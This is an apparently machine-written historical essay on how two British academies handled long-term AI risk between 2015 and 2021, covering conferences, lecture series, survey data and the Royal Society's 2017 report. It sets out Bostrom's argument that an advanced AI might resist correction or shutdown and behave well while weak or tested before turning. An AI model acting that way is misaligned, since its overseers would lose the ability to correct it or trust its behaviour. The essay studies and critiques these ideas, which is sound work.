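# How the Royal Society and the British Academy treated long-term AI risk, 2015 to 2021

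## The two academies and the warning about superintelligence

The Royal Society is Britain's national academy for science, and the British Academy is its national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Both are self-governing bodies of scholars who elect their own members, honour research and advise government. Between 2015 and 2021 they published reports on artificial intelligence (AI), held conferences and lectures about it, gave evidence to Parliament and studied public opinion. Around the same time, some well-known scientists, including the Royal Society fellows Martin Rees and Stephen Hawking, warned that machines more capable than people might escape human control.

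The warning was about machines that nobody had yet built. The AI of 2015 was narrow AI, meaning systems that perform a specific task well but cannot do most other things. A chess program, for example, cannot play draughts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the broad range of intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly all of them. Long-term AI risk is the danger from AGI or superintelligence, as distinct from harm caused by systems already in use, such as a biased hiring program or an unsafe driverless car. At its worst it is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which could happen if people survived in large numbers but lost any say over their own future.

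### Fellows, elections and money

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, and the British Academy, founded in 1902, are neighbours on Carlton House Terrace in London. Nobody can apply to join either one. Their members, called fellows, put FRS or FBA after their names.

Under the Royal Society's current statutes (2025), two fellows who know a candidate's scientific work sign a certificate proposing them. Committees of fellows advise on which candidates are strongest. Council, the governing board, then lists up to 85 of them a year (the limit was lower between 2015 and 2021), and each needs two-thirds of the votes cast by fellows to be elected.

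The British Academy elects its fellows through 21 subject sections. According to the Academy's *How our Fellows are elected*, each section collects names, seeks reports from outside scholars and holds a secret ballot. Its recommendations go through a humanities or social sciences group to the Academy's Council, and fellows vote at the annual meeting in July. Most fields gain only one or two fellows a year, even those with several hundred active scholars. The yearly limit for scholars based in the UK was once 52, according to the British Academy, and has since risen to 58.

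Fellows elect a candidate for distinguished work in the candidate's own field. An astronomer becomes an FRS for work in astronomy, and the election does not assess the astronomer's views on AI.

Both academies are charities funded largely by public money. The British Academy's *Handbook for Fellows 2024–2025* (2024) attributes most of the Academy's income to government sources and presents private gifts partly as a way to protect its independence. The Royal Society's largest source of income is a government grant, most of which it passes on to researchers. Much of the rest comes from investments, publishing, donations and fellows' annual contributions. Neither academy is part of the state, however. The British Academy's *How our Fellowship works* states that the Academy is not a public body, although it handles public funds.

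Ministers and their advisers can ask the academies for advice. The Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology, for example, asked the British Academy how governments might secure public trust in science advice, and the Academy finished its report in March 2024. But no statute obliges the government to follow an academy's recommendations, or even to answer them. An academy's influence therefore rests on its reputation, which academies are careful to protect. In its policy on public statements, the British Academy credits its standing partly to not commenting regularly on current affairs. Before it speaks, its officers ask whether the subject lies within its expertise, whether fellows are likely to agree, whether speaking privately to government would work as well, and whether silence would harm it more than speaking. That policy was new in 2024, so it is only indirect evidence of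 how the Academy weighed such things five or eight years earlier.

### Who speaks for an academy

Statements about AI can come out of an academy in several ways, which can be ranked by their very different levels of authority.

A fellow's own opinion carries the least institutional authority. The Royal Society's *Code of Conduct and Disciplinary Regulations* allows fellows to speak on the Society's behalf only if Council has approved it beforehand. When they speak for themselves, they must still try to uphold the Society's reputation. The British Academy has similar rules. Only its president, vice-presidents and chief executive may issue statements in its name. Fellows who want to say something publicly, alone or as a group, must make clear that they do so in a personal capacity, so even an open letter signed by forty fellows expresses only their personal opinions. The Academy advises fellows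 to use the letters FBA and not to mention the Academy itself in the text.

(The Royal Society's Council agreed this code in February 2022, and the British Academy's rules come from the 2024 handbook, so both are later than the years in question. The Royal Society was already separating personal from institutional views in 2015 and 2017, though, as its publications from those years show.)

In May 2015 the Royal Society held a conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sat on a panel. According to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2015), Bostrom described both the benefits of superintelligent machines and the existential risk of developing them. His invitation is evidence that the organisers thought the subject deserved a hearing, but not that the Society agreed with him.

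The written report of an event is easy to misread because it carries the academy's name and design and looks like a policy document. The Royal Society's *Machine learning Conference report*, which came out of the same day, opens with a disclaimer that the comments and recommendations are the speakers' and not necessarily the Society's. One passage describes how Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, hoped to create AGI, in the sense of machines that learn from raw inputs and operate across a wide range of tasks. It would be a mistake to cite that passage as the Royal Society's judgement that AGI is possible. The two academies' joint project on data includes both records of discussion and the academies' own findings. The British Academy's *Data governance* lists three reports of discussions at seminars in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and a review that gives the findings.

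The policy report that Council has approved is at the top. One example is the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017). A working group of fourteen experts, acting as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, oversaw the project. Four outside reviewers then refereed the technical content and presentation, though the Society did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Only after that did Council approve the report. Council's members are the Society's trustees, and the Society's *Trustees’ report and financial statements* (2017) confirms that at the time they were fellows elected by other fellows.

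Even this does not show what the fellows as a whole think. The British Academy issues a statement only when it expects broad agreement among fellows, and it does not claim that all of them agree. The same caution applies to a policy report, which a council approves on behalf of well over a thousand people, most of whom had no part in writing it.

Some cases are hard to place on the ladder. A president has authority that an ordinary fellow lacks, but may also write an article as a private person, and a former president no longer has that authority. Evidence to Parliament ranks high when an academy submits it in its own name, but low when a fellow testifies as an individual expert.

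More people could therefore object to a claim as it moves from a panel discussion towards a Council-approved report. A contested claim may be acceptable from a panellist but never reach such a report, even if nobody decided that it was false.

### The argument for long-term AI risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the fullest published statement of the warning when the academies began their work on AI. Its argument has four premises, and critics have raised serious objections to each.

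It starts from the claim that machines could exceed human ability. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, Bostrom reasoned, so engineers who do have foresight might manage it too, and they would not be confined to biological parts. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through some two billion cycles. As for when, he reported surveys of AI researchers whose median answers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and 90% by 2075. (Bostrom himself thought that those medians put too little weight on later dates.)

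He also offered a simple way to think about how fast a machine might improve once it got near the human level:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R, which he called recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, O depends on their number and skill. If the system instead does most of the work on itself, so that O grows in proportion to I, then intelligence grows exponentially as long as R stays constant. If each advance is harder than the last, so that R also rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. The pace of growth therefore depends heavily on R, which nobody knew how to measure.

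The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the main objection to this premise in a 2014 essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He argued that people were mistaking real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a mind with its own intentions, which he thought might be centuries away.

The next premise is that a highly capable machine will not necessarily have good goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal might be to make paperclips. Giving the machine a goal that sounds kind would not be enough either. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, since that satisfies the instruction as written. Bostrom argued that the machine might understand very well what its makers had meant and still have no reason to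 act on it, because its goal is the one they actually installed. This was his answer to the usual objection that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also be clever enough to understand what they meant.

From there he argued that most goals reward gaining resources and resisting correction. The paperclip machine can make more paperclips if it has more energy and raw material. Switching it off or giving it a better goal would mean fewer paperclips, so either change is a loss by the standard of its present goal. This reasoning doesn't depend on the machine feeling fear or hatred, and it applies equally to a machine that calculates digits of pi. Bostrom also warned of what he called the treacherous turn. While such a machine is still weak, its best course is to cooperate, so good behaviour under test would not show that it was safe. Critics object that the reasoning fits only a system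 that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period, and that engineers can build useful machines that do a limited job and stop. This objection narrows the premise considerably, but doesn't refute it unless there are also grounds to think that nobody will build the open-ended kind.

The last premise is that people must solve the control problem beforehand, which means making a very capable system pursue what its makers intend and remain correctable by them. Bostrom sorted the possible solutions into limits on what a system can do, such as cutting it off from the outside world, and ways of shaping what it wants. He doubted that limits would hold for long against a system cleverer than the people enforcing them. If a machine successfully resists correction, its makers may not get a second attempt. The standard reply is that engineers have always made technology safe by building it, watching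 it fail and repairing it, and that nobody can design safeguards for a machine whose workings nobody can yet describe. Much of this dispute depends on how fast capability rises. A slow rise will produce many small failures to learn from, but if capability rises as the exponential case describes, there may be very few.

The argument does not depend on superintelligence being near, so somebody who thinks it is a century away can accept all four premises. The answer "not for a long time" is therefore weak without some reason to believe that work on control will take less time than work on capability, or that work on control cannot usefully start yet.

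### Four ways to treat a risk

An academy document can respond to this argument in one of four ways. The examples below all come from an imaginary report on AI and society.

| Treatment | What the writers do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Mention the risk and move on | "Some commentators fear that superintelligent machines could threaten humanity." |
| Assessed | Weigh the arguments and reach a judgement | "We asked whether an advanced system would resist correction. We find this plausible for open-ended goals and unlikely for limited tasks, and we recommend research on the difference." |
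| Deferred | Put the risk off as too distant | "General intelligence remains decades away, so we concentrate on systems in use today." |
| Omitted | Say nothing about it | A chapter on risks covers privacy, bias and jobs, and ends there. |

A working group that examined Bostrom's premises and rejected them all would have assessed the risk as fully as one that accepted them. A deferral rests on a forecast, and readers can check whether the document gives any grounds for it. Omission is the hardest to interpret because its significance depends on the document's purpose. Readers would not expect a report on hospital records to mention superintelligence, but its absence from a report on the long-term future of AI would need explaining.

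An academy's position also has to be judged by which statements it endorsed. A panellist can spend half an hour assessing existential risk at an academy's conference without committing the academy to anything, but even a single sentence deferring the question is the academy's own position if it appears in a report that Council has approved.

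## Conferences and lectures: Bostrom in 2015 and the "You and AI" series in 2018

The conference where Bostrom spoke on 22 May 2015 was mostly about science and industry. It was the first in a series called Breakthrough Science and Technologies, which the Royal Society started partly to bring researchers and companies closer together. Hermann Hauser FRS, an entrepreneur and investor, organised it with Robert Ghanea-Hercock, a research scientist at the telecommunications company BT. The Royal Society counted over 150 delegates from business, universities, government and the media.

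Most of the 13 speakers described work already under way, such as new computer chips, the detection of malicious software and the vision system of a robot vacuum cleaner. Six worked at least part-time for technology companies. Only three, not including Bostrom, were fellows of the Royal Society.

### What Hinton and Hassabis expected

Geoffrey Hinton FRS, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, gave a keynote on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers and adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the error. In 2012 Hinton's network won an image-recognition competition with an error rate of 16%. By 2015 Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu had brought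 the rate below 5%, about the human rate.

Hinton thought that similar methods could lead to what he called natural reasoning. A network would turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing a thought, then learn which thoughts lead to which others. He added that computing resources were still a few orders of magnitude (perhaps a thousandfold) short of what human-level understanding would need.

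Demis Hassabis was more direct about the aim, saying that DeepMind, which Google then owned, intended to build AGI and use it to solve everything else. Its main method was reinforcement learning, in which a system pursues a goal by trial and error. The system observes its surroundings, usually incompletely, builds a model of them and chooses the action that seems most likely to serve its goal. It then uses the result to choose better next time. DeepMind had tested such systems on 1980s Atari games, and they beat professional players at several, starting with only the pixels on the screen. The board game Go was among the next things it planned to try.

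Hassabis also said that nobody knew how to make a machine good at applying what it learned in one setting to another, as people can. The machine would have to work out which features of a new situation matter, represent them as abstract concepts, and pick out the stored knowledge that applies.

A system that learns to pursue a goal in an unfamiliar environment is close to the kind of machine Bostrom's argument is about. The Royal Society's conference report explains how DeepMind hoped to build one, but its account of the talk does not mention how the makers would choose the goal or correct the system afterwards. Those questions came up only in the panel discussion.

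### The panel on longer-term effects

Bostrom shared the panel with Malcolm Grant, the chairman of NHS England, and Nick Jennings, the government's chief scientific adviser on national security. They discussed the longer-term social and economic impact of machine learning, and each understood that topic differently.

Grant talked about medicine. He thought software could help to read the some forty million imaging investigations that the National Health Service carried out each year. Patients might one day talk to a machine instead of a doctor, but he believed this was a long way off.

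Jennings was worried about people who hand their judgement to what he called a dumb machine, like drivers who follow their satnav blindly. He wanted computers to suggest ideas while people kept making decisions. In his example from disaster relief, a drone flies over the damaged area and alerts people to anything important, and they decide how to respond. His worry is also about losing control, but it is almost the reverse of Bostrom's, because people give way to a machine that is less capable than they are and can take control back by paying attention.

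Bostrom did not argue that people should stop developing AI. The trade publication Computing covered what appears to be the same talk under a headline about making sure AI does not overpower us. In the summary of that story in Computing's *The Royal Society*, he also calls AI a "key portal" on the way to humanity's long-term potential.

The conference report groups remarks by subject instead of transcribing the discussion. It contains no reply to Bostrom from either of the other panellists, so it does not show whether anyone in the room found his argument convincing.

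### How the conference report handled the warning

The Society issued the report in December 2015. The report carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the speakers' own, but the Society had said it would use the reports from this series to influence policy makers.

In their foreword, Hauser and Ghanea-Hercock acknowledged a "heated public debate" about the challenges that future AI might pose to humanity, then wrote that it was important to focus on the economic benefits too. They expected the greatest benefit in the near future to come from medical diagnosis and drug development, and they called for more graduates in science and engineering. They did not dismiss the debate or give any reason to think that the danger was remote or the argument mistaken, but they did not come back to it.

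The section on the longer-term future takes up part of one page out of 18. It begins with a survey of when experts expected human-level machines. It then describes how such machines might do science better than people and help with problems too large for one human lifetime, such as climate change. Next, it gives Bostrom's recommendation that researchers establish a field of enquiry into the control problem. The report suggests that ethics boards like DeepMind's and collaboration between leading mathematicians and computer scientists might be part of the answer.

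Someone who had not read *Superintelligence* would have found this hard to follow. The section covers only benefits before the recommendation and never explains why a superintelligent machine would be difficult to control. It leaves out the orthogonality thesis, the reasons a machine might resist correction, and the treacherous turn. It also doesn't specify who should pay for the research or where it should happen.

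(Another section has the word "control" in its heading, but it deals with quality control. It discusses whether diagnostic software should have to reach a certified level of accuracy, for example, and whether standards bodies should accredit whole systems or the algorithms inside them.)

The strongest wording is in the unsigned summary, in a list of questions for the future. The list starts with the ethical use of personal data, jobs and the supply of skilled workers, and ends with how to avoid the "existential threats posed by an artificial 'superintelligence' motivated towards non-human goals". Unlike the recommendation about the control problem, this last question is not attributed to Bostrom, and its wording assumes that the threats are real.

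This is limited evidence, because the summary condenses a day of talks, only one of which is known to have dealt with existential risk, and the disclaimer applies to the whole document. The summary's next paragraph is about preparing data and using machine learning in practice. Most likely, somebody compressed Bostrom's talk into half a sentence and left out his name. Even so, a reader in government who read the summary would have found existential risk on a Royal Society list of important questions, with no hint that it was controversial.

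### The survey behind the date of 2050

According to the conference report, half of the leading experts in a recent survey believed that human-level machine intelligence could arrive by 2050. Bostrom had carried out the survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, and it is one source of the dates in his book. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explained that they had asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that there would be a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

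The conference report's summary of the answers is imprecise. Somebody who gives 2050 as the year for a 50% chance thinks the machine is just as likely to arrive later or never, so it is misleading to say that this person expects it by 2050. If "could" only means that there is some real chance, far more than half of the respondents probably agreed, since the median year for a 10% chance was 2022.

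The questionnaire went to four groups. A later question asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (an existential catastrophe).

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
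| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Müller and Bostrom drew the first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, from conferences they had organised or hosted. People who attend a conference on AGI are likely to think AGI is possible. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that these participants knew who was asking, and the invitation mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in his book. Fewer than a third of the most-cited researchers answered, and those who did may already have been interested in the question. Some people belonged to two groups, and their answers counted once in each.

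The averages also leave out anyone who answered "never". Only seven respondents did so for the 50% chance, which makes little difference, but 28 did for the 90% chance. The survey paper itself questions the value of such forecasts. It points out that predictions about AI tend to fall around 25 years ahead whenever they are made, and 2040 was about 27 years away when most respondents replied.

In the table, the choice of groups appears to affect the estimated risk of existential catastrophe much more than the expected date of human-level machines. The AGI participants expected such machines only ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers did, so the conference report's date is a fairly good summary of what respondents expected. But the AGI participants thought an existential catastrophe three times as likely, and most of the responses behind the overall figure of 18% came from people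 who attended the survey team's own events.

Still, 8% is a high probability for the worst possible outcome, and it comes from the group with perhaps the least reason to share Bostrom's views. The conference report did not mention the question about harm. The answer would have given readers some reason for the recommendation about the control problem and some idea of how much experts disagreed.

### A public panel in January 2017

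The Royal Society raised the subject of an AI takeover with a general audience in January 2017, at a discussion chaired by the physicist and broadcaster Brian Cox. In *Brian Cox presents Science Matters* (2017), the organisers asked whether people should worry about AI taking over the world, or whether there were "bigger and more imminent challenges". This wording presents the two concerns as rivals and combines size with imminence, although a distant danger may be larger than an imminent one.

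The five panellists included Peter Donnelly FRS, who chaired the working group for the Society's policy report on machine learning, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who had advised the makers of *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that deceives people. Lizzie Riach attended for *Felix*, Imperial College London's student newspaper, and wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the evening cleared up her fears. She noted that the machine that had beaten a Go champion could do nothing else, and that the panellists had stressed that such systems are limited by design to the tasks people give them.

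That is a good answer to someone who fears the AI of 2017, but it does not address Bostrom's argument, which is about later systems. According to Riach, the panellists also admitted that the most complex systems often provided almost no information about how they reached their results. She left more worried about what large technology companies would do with personal data.

### The "You and AI" programme

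In October 2017 the Royal Society (2017) announced that it and DeepMind would produce a series of public lectures on AI in 2018. It had found that only one person in ten recognised the term "machine learning", and it wanted to explain the technology and get people talking about its effects. A steering group under Angela McLean FRS, a mathematical biologist, oversaw the lectures.

The series consisted of seven events:

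| Date in 2018 | Speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Demis Hassabis | The history, capabilities and frontiers of AI |
| 3 May | Marcus du Sautoy FRS with a panel from Microsoft, Apple and universities | Applications in healthcare, science and robotics |
| 11 June | Cynthia Dwork, computer scientist | Algorithmic fairness |
| 17 July | Kate Crawford, scholar of the social effects of AI | Bias and inequality |
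| 11 September | Joseph Stiglitz, economist, with Diane Coyle | The future of work |
| 28 October, Manchester | Jim Al-Khalili with Wendy Hall, Neil Lawrence and Ewa Luger | Questions from the public |
| 11 December, Barbican, London | Brian Cox with Peter Donnelly, Vivienne Ming and Suchi Saria | Questions from the public |

When the Royal Society (2018) announced the first details of the series in April, it promised experts from fields including anthropology, philosophy, economics and law. None of the main lecturers was a philosopher, and the Society did not bill anyone as a specialist in long-term AI risk. It did not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control in its announcements of the seven events. McLean said that AI was already changing people's lives, rather than being decades away. The public concerns she mentioned were about jobs and physical harm, such as accidents with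 self-driving cars.

The programme shows whom the organisers put on stage, but not whom they invited without success or what they thought about the subjects they left out. There is some later evidence of how the Society saw the series. In November 2023, after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Royal Society (2023) listed "You and AI" among its work on near-term challenges and warned that hype could distract from such challenges. That description fits the programme, but the Society wrote it five years later, when the public argument about AI had changed a great deal.

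### What the speakers told their audiences

The Royal Society's *You and AI* page has videos and a written summary of the series, and people who attended some of the events described them. These sources can show more about what the lecturers said and what the audience asked than the subjects of the lectures do.

Two school students wrote for the Royal Society (2018) about Hassabis's opening lecture. He told them that systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could perform only one task, whereas people can switch between many. Go had still been a future test for AI in 2015, but by the time of the lecture AlphaGo had beaten a world champion. DeepMind had since built AlphaZero, which could learn several games by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after only four hours of practice. One student wondered afterwards whether intelligence could be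 created "inorganically", and the other thought that the computer now had, in some sense, a mind of its own.

So Hassabis did explain the difference between narrow and more general systems, and his listeners understood that DeepMind was moving from the first towards the second. Neither student mentioned any danger of losing control, but each wrote just a few paragraphs about what had impressed them and could easily have left out a passing warning.

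Dwork's lecture came closer to Bostrom's concerns than its title suggests. In the Royal Society (2018) announcement of the remaining dates, she explained that programs pick up objectionable values from historical data, and that even defining fairness is a major challenge, let alone achieving it. She had helped to define privacy mathematically and expected fairness to be harder. Bostrom's example of the machine that paralyses faces into smiles involves the same difficulty, since its makers also failed to turn something they cared about into an exact instruction. The consequences differ, because a court or an employer can withdraw an unfair program but nobody could withdraw the machine Bostrom was describing.

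Stiglitz's slides for the lecture, *You and AI*, described AI as machines that learn faster than people and can replace them in many areas, even complicated ones, but he did not conclude that the machines themselves might become dangerous. According to Times Higher Education's *Joseph Stiglitz* (2018), he warned that AI could bring "a new era of fascism" if governments mishandled its effect on work. He argued that it would make some jobs obsolete and increase inequality, and he linked lost jobs and low wages to support for Donald Trump. In answer to questions, he called for spending on education like that of the United States after the Second World War, when the government paid for veterans to go to university. The Society was clearly willing to let a lecturer alarm people, since he was warning of large-scale political disaster. That disaster would come from how people reacted to unemployment,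 and governments could prevent it with familiar policies.

The public had a larger part in the last two events. According to Luger's record of the Manchester panel, the University of Edinburgh's *You & AI (Royal Society Panel)*, the event sold out and the panellists received questions from the public in advance. The Barbican's page for the London event, *You and AI* (2018), also invited people to send questions beforehand. It suggested that they think about the challenges and opportunities of the next decade, and gave the example of whether AI can tell a joke.

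Collecting questions early doesn't show that anybody screened out questions about superintelligence, though it lets organisers choose among them. A whole evening of questions from the public might well have included one. The announcements and attendees' accounts support only the narrower claim that the Society did not make loss of control the subject of any of the seven events. Only the recordings could support a claim that nobody raised it in the whole series. The Centre for Human Genetics' *Watch Prof Peter Donnelly speak at Royal Society AI event* (2018) confirms that the full recording of the Barbican event was online within a week.

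### DeepMind's part in the lectures

The terms of DeepMind's involvement are unclear. The 2017 announcement presented the company as a joint producer, but the announcements in 2018 described it as a supporter, and the Barbican named the Royal Society alone as producer. None of them disclosed how much DeepMind contributed or whether it helped choose the speakers. Hassabis said in the April announcement that the company was supporting the series because people needed a genuine understanding of AI to anticipate and direct its effects.

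There are reasons to suspect that DeepMind had some influence. Its chief executive gave the opening lecture and had served on the working group for the Society's 2017 report. The company was trying to build AGI, so it had an obvious interest in how the public first heard about the technology.

The programme gives little support to the suspicion. Hassabis was the only speaker the Society announced as coming from DeepMind, and the panels included people from Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. A sponsor that wanted only good publicity would probably not have chosen Crawford. She had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and much of her work was about discrimination by automated systems.

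DeepMind's sponsorship does not explain why the series concentrated on the present, because that preference existed before the company agreed to support the lectures. In 2015, Hauser and Ghanea-Hercock turned from the debate about humanity's future to economic value, and the organisers of the January 2017 panel contrasted an AI takeover with more imminent challenges. DeepMind could have reinforced this preference.

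### Meetings with two American academies

On 31 January and 1 February 2017 the Society also discussed AI with the US National Academy of Sciences at the Sackler Forum in Washington, a meeting of British and American scientists. The two presidents, Marcia McNutt and Venki Ramakrishnan, wrote a foreword to the National Academy's report of the meeting, *The Frontiers of Machine Learning*. They discussed uses in healthcare, transport and finance, and how countries could benefit from them. They did not mention AGI or loss of control, but the omissions don't mean very much because the foreword is only a few paragraphs long.

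On 8 November 2018 the Royal Society held a workshop at Stanford University with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Society's summary covers fairness, democracy and interpretability, the ability to understand why a system produced a particular result. Participants distinguished systems that are understandable by design from those that researchers have to examine with special tools. They thought that understanding a system could help users assess risks and see how it might fail.

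Interpretability also matters for the control problem. Tests of behaviour could miss a treacherous turn, so people would want to examine a machine's workings too. The summary describes interpretability as something that developers, users and regulators need for existing systems, and does not connect it to the control problem.

The Royal Society's workshop note, *AI, society and social good*, introduces the Society's 2017 policy report as a study of the next five to ten years. The 2015 conference series and the Barbican event also looked about a decade ahead. Even if experts expected human-level machines around 2050, a ten-year limit was not enough reason to leave the subject out, judging by the most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Half of those who gave a date saw at least a 10% chance of such machines by 2024, within ten years of Bostrom's appearance at the Society.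 Only 29 researchers in that group replied, and they may not have been typical of the field.

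## The Royal Society's 2017 machine learning report

On 25 April 2017 the Royal Society published the 128-page policy report from its machine learning project. Council approved the report, so it states the Society's own position.

### How the Society set the scope

Planning began soon after the conference at which Bostrom spoke. The Royal Society's *Project scope* lists a Core Group of eight experts, chaired by the plant biologist Ottoline Leyser FRS, who met over the summer of 2015 to write terms of reference. Council approved the terms in September, and the Society launched the project in November.

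The terms focused the project on existing uses of machine learning and those likely within five to ten years. The project would explain the technology to policymakers, the public and industry, identify the scientific, ethical and legal problems it raised, and show how Britain could benefit from it. It would give less attention to robotics and drones, employment, and automated decisions within government, because other bodies had studied these subjects or were doing so. Long-term risk is not on this list, and the published terms don't show why. The Core Group may have assumed that the ten-year limit already ruled it out, or may never have discussed it.

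The working group did not keep strictly to these limits. The Royal Society's finished report has about seven pages on employment, although the terms of reference had ruled out covering it in detail. This was probably in part because participants in the Society's public dialogue had kept raising the subject without prompting. Those pages also look more than ten years ahead. They include an estimate that up to 30% of British jobs may be susceptible to automation by the 2030s, and they place Britain in the "foothills" of changes that will take decades. The terms of reference therefore only partly explain the silence about long-term risk, since the working group went beyond them for a subject it considered important.

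The group also narrowed the report's scope by choosing examples people would recognise from everyday life. In footnote 27, it said that defence and financial trading might raise similar ethical challenges but were not the focus. The report later lists automated trading among the tasks that machines were taking over, but it never mentions autonomous weapons. The word "similar" is doubtful for defence, because a biased loan program harms people by mistake and a weapon harms them on purpose. Armed forces also have strong reasons to let machines act faster than a person can check them, so leaving out defence removed one of the more obvious settings in which people might give up control.

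### The working group

Peter Donnelly FRS chaired the working group of fourteen.

| Member | Field | Post | Academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Donnelly | Statistics and genetics | University of Oxford | FRS |
| Margaret Boden | Cognitive science | University of Sussex | FBA |
| Roger Brownsword | Law | King's College London | Neither |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Machine learning | University of Cambridge; Uber from March 2017 | FRS |
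| Nathan Griffiths | Computer science | University of Warwick | Neither |
| Demis Hassabis | AI | Google DeepMind | Neither |
| Sabine Hauert | Robotics | University of Bristol | Neither |
| Hermann Hauser | Technology investment | Amadeus Capital Partners | FRS |
| Nick Jennings | AI | Imperial College London | Neither |
| Neil Lawrence | Machine learning | University of Sheffield; Amazon from September 2016 | Neither |
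| Sofia Olhede | Statistics | University College London | Neither |
| Marcus du Sautoy | Mathematics | University of Oxford | FRS |
| Yee-Whye Teh | Machine learning | University of Oxford; DeepMind from August 2016 | Neither |
| Janet Thornton | Bioinformatics | European Bioinformatics Institute | FRS |

Half of the group's members worked on AI, machine learning or robotics. Most of the group belonged to neither academy. Five members were fellows of the Royal Society, and Boden, who had written about AI since the 1970s, was the only fellow of the British Academy.

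Hassabis was the only member with a post at a large technology company when the project began. Teh, Lawrence and Ghahramani took such posts in the nine months before publication, bringing the total to four. The Royal Society disclosed these appointments in the report, and members declared any potential conflicts of interest.

The Society described this kind of recruitment as a problem in the report, and three members of the group had joined technology companies by the time it was published. Such companies could outbid universities for researchers. The Society feared a "research monoculture" in which a few companies' interests would determine what the field studied and questions of social concern might go unanswered.

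There is little evidence that these ties explain what the report left out. Company influence would most obviously have softened the passages about personal data, but the Society wrote that people were giving up privacy in a "Faustian pact", without informed consent, and that the relationship between citizens and technology companies needed attention. The companies also did not all have the same interest in AGI. DeepMind was trying to build it, and one of its researchers had co-written a 2016 paper on how to stop a machine from resisting interruption.

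Ignorance is an even weaker explanation. At least four of the group's fourteen members (Hauser, Hassabis, Ghahramani and Jennings) had taken part in the 2015 conference, where Bostrom set out the warning. Still, nobody in the group specialised in long-term AI risk, although Oxford and Cambridge both had research centres that did.

The four reviewers were unlikely to correct this. They were Mike Lynch, an entrepreneur; Genevra Richardson, a professor of law; Chris Williams, a professor of machine learning; and Tom Simpson, who taught philosophy and public policy at Oxford. As technical referees, they did not have to ask whether the scope was too narrow, and Simpson had belonged to the Core Group that set it.

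### What the report told readers about AGI

A search of the full text for four terms gives these counts:

| Term | Uses |
|---|---|
| "superintelligence" | 0 |
| "existential" | 0 |
| "general intelligence" | 1 |
| "safety" | 7 |

The word "safety" appears seven times in the report, twice in the account of public opinion, twice in the discussion of governance, and three times in the chapter on research. Only the last use connects safety with control.

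Word counts can mislead because a writer may discuss a danger in other terms. For example, the phrase "human-level intelligence" occurs twice in the report, once where the Royal Society explained that machine learning was not approaching it, and once in the passage in section 1.5 that contains the only reference to AGI.

The Society began that passage by noting that people often take AI to mean intelligence with fully human capabilities. It wrote that such intelligence, or AGI, was receiving a lot of media attention but was "still some time from being delivered". The Society added that it was unclear when AGI would be possible, then turned to robots in the next paragraph.

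Readers learn from this that AGI is distant, but not that anybody considers it dangerous, so they cannot know why the distance might matter. The forecast has no number, supporting argument or footnote, although the report has 184 footnotes. The 2015 conference report had at least given a date and mentioned a survey, though it summarised the answers loosely.

The wording is also less sceptical than it looks. The Society questioned when AGI would be possible, but not whether it would be. It described interest in AGI as a matter of media attention, although a member of its own working group ran a company whose stated goal was AGI.

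A few pages later, the report listed limitations of machine learning that would have supported the forecast better. Computers had difficulty applying what they learned in one area to another. They lacked common sense, so when they failed they might fail badly, whereas a person who doesn't know what to do usually does something fairly harmless. They also had a limited understanding of what people intend, which would cause trouble for robot helpers and driverless cars. The Society could have argued that AGI was distant because these problems were hard, but it presented them as limits on the use of existing systems and added that technical advances might remove some of them.

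The remark about human intentions covers only part of the control problem. The Society was describing a machine that fails to understand what its users want. Better technology might fix that, but it would not make Bostrom's machine safe, because that machine already understands what its makers want.

The report's focus on machine learning made AGI easier to set aside. The Society described machine learning as a kind of narrow AI, which placed AGI in some other field. But DeepMind was using machine learning to pursue AGI, as Hassabis had explained at the Society's conference, and a definition based on what the technology could do in 2017 was a poor guide to what it might do later.

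The section on employment shows that uncertainty alone did not have to end the discussion. Predictions about jobs differed enormously, so the Society set out the competing estimates, explained why they disagreed, and recommended "no regrets" steps, such as teaching statistics, that would be useful whatever happened. It could have handled AGI in the same way, with a page on the range of expert forecasts and a modest proposal for research that would be worthwhile on any of them. Employment deserved more space because automation had already changed many people's jobs and AGI had harmed nobody, but AGI still deserved more than a single unsupported sentence.

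### Robustness, security and control

Chapter 6 describes the research the Royal Society wanted funding bodies to support. Two of its sections are relevant to how people keep control of machines.

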